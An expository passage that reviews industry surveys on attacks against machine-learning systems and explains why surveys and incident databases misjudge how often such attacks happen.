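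### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Surveys can reach organisations that have never appeared in an incident report. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried most about targeted phishing and malware.

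The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six. Adversarial examples, which researchers had studied heavily, got two. Attacks using altered physical objects got none, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The votes add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations had only one, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain the fear of poisoning, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. In MITRE's catalogue, only two of the 18 incidents involve poisoning.

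Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had already got around their AI systems, and how likely they thought an attack was in the next 12 months. Some participants had encountered evasion or poisoning, but Grosse and colleagues concluded that such attacks were less common than ordinary security incidents. Participants also worried more about ordinary threats, such as stolen computing resources. An organisation's size, its field and how long it had used machine learning did not predict whether it had encountered an attack, though a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 139.

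Earlier interviews that Grosse and colleagues cite also suggest that fear of attacks is more common than experience of them. Mirsky and colleagues found that 22 organisations regarded 24 of 33 ways of using AI in attacks as a significant threat. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 machine-learning practitioners and found evidence of only rudimentary attacks on AI systems. The two groups answered different questions, so their answers do not give a ratio of fear to experience.

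In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people who said they knew more about attacks on machine learning also rated those attacks as more relevant. They may understand a danger that others miss, or they may have read more about laboratory attacks. Participants who dismissed an attack often had a practical reason, such as that outsiders had no opportunity to carry it out on their system.

Both surveys came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had no questions about prompt injection, so they are a poor guide to what companies that now run agents fear or have experienced.

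### Why the reports and surveys mislead

Victims may not notice an attack, and those that notice may not admit it. Suppose that 20% of organisations have suffered an attack, a quarter of those noticed, and half of those that noticed report it in a survey. Only 2.5% of all organisations would correctly report an attack. Now suppose that 3% of the other 80% mistakenly report an ordinary malfunction as an attack, which adds 2.4%. The survey would show a rate of about 5%, a quarter of the true figure, and almost half of the reports would be wrong. Grosse and colleagues found that participants did confuse accidental failures with attacks.

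The choice of participants can also distort the result. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, whose members probably know and worry more about attacks than most. Nine people declined because they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or thought it irrelevant to their work, which probably made attacks look more common than they are. Another declined for reasons of confidentiality, which may have hidden an attack. Kumar and colleagues' sample also leaned towards worried organisations, since 22 of the 28 were in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and security.

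Experts disagree about what to report. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera, which could be an attack or normal behaviour. They add that companies may keep using a model with a known flaw, which gives them little reason to publicise an attack that others could repeat.

Databases favour striking cases and can make one report look like several. In a fact sheet promoting the catalogue, MITRE (2023) used the Shanghai fraud as its example of a real attack and described the $77 million as losses. AVID (2023), another database, repeats MITRE's account and labels the case an adversarial example, although the fraudsters used animated photographs rather than small changes computed to fool a model. Neither entry independently confirms the sum. The same event can also appear twice in one database. The AI Incident Database lists Microsoft's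 apology for Tay under incident 628, while MITRE's entry on Tay links to incident 6 in the same database.

Many of the people who report attacks also sell protection against them. Security companies carried out about half of the 50 exercises in MITRE's catalogue. One of these companies, iProov (2025), sells identity checks and used a deepfake video to fool a face check on a financial app. It describes the published case as "independent, third-party validation", although its own staff performed the test. The attack may still have worked as described, but a company has little reason to submit attacks that failed.

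The surveys have commercial links too. Kumar and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which sells machine-learning and security services, and Bieringer worked at QuantPi, which tests AI systems. Both groups still reported that practitioners were more concerned about ordinary security, a finding that is more credible because it does not help anyone sell protection for models.
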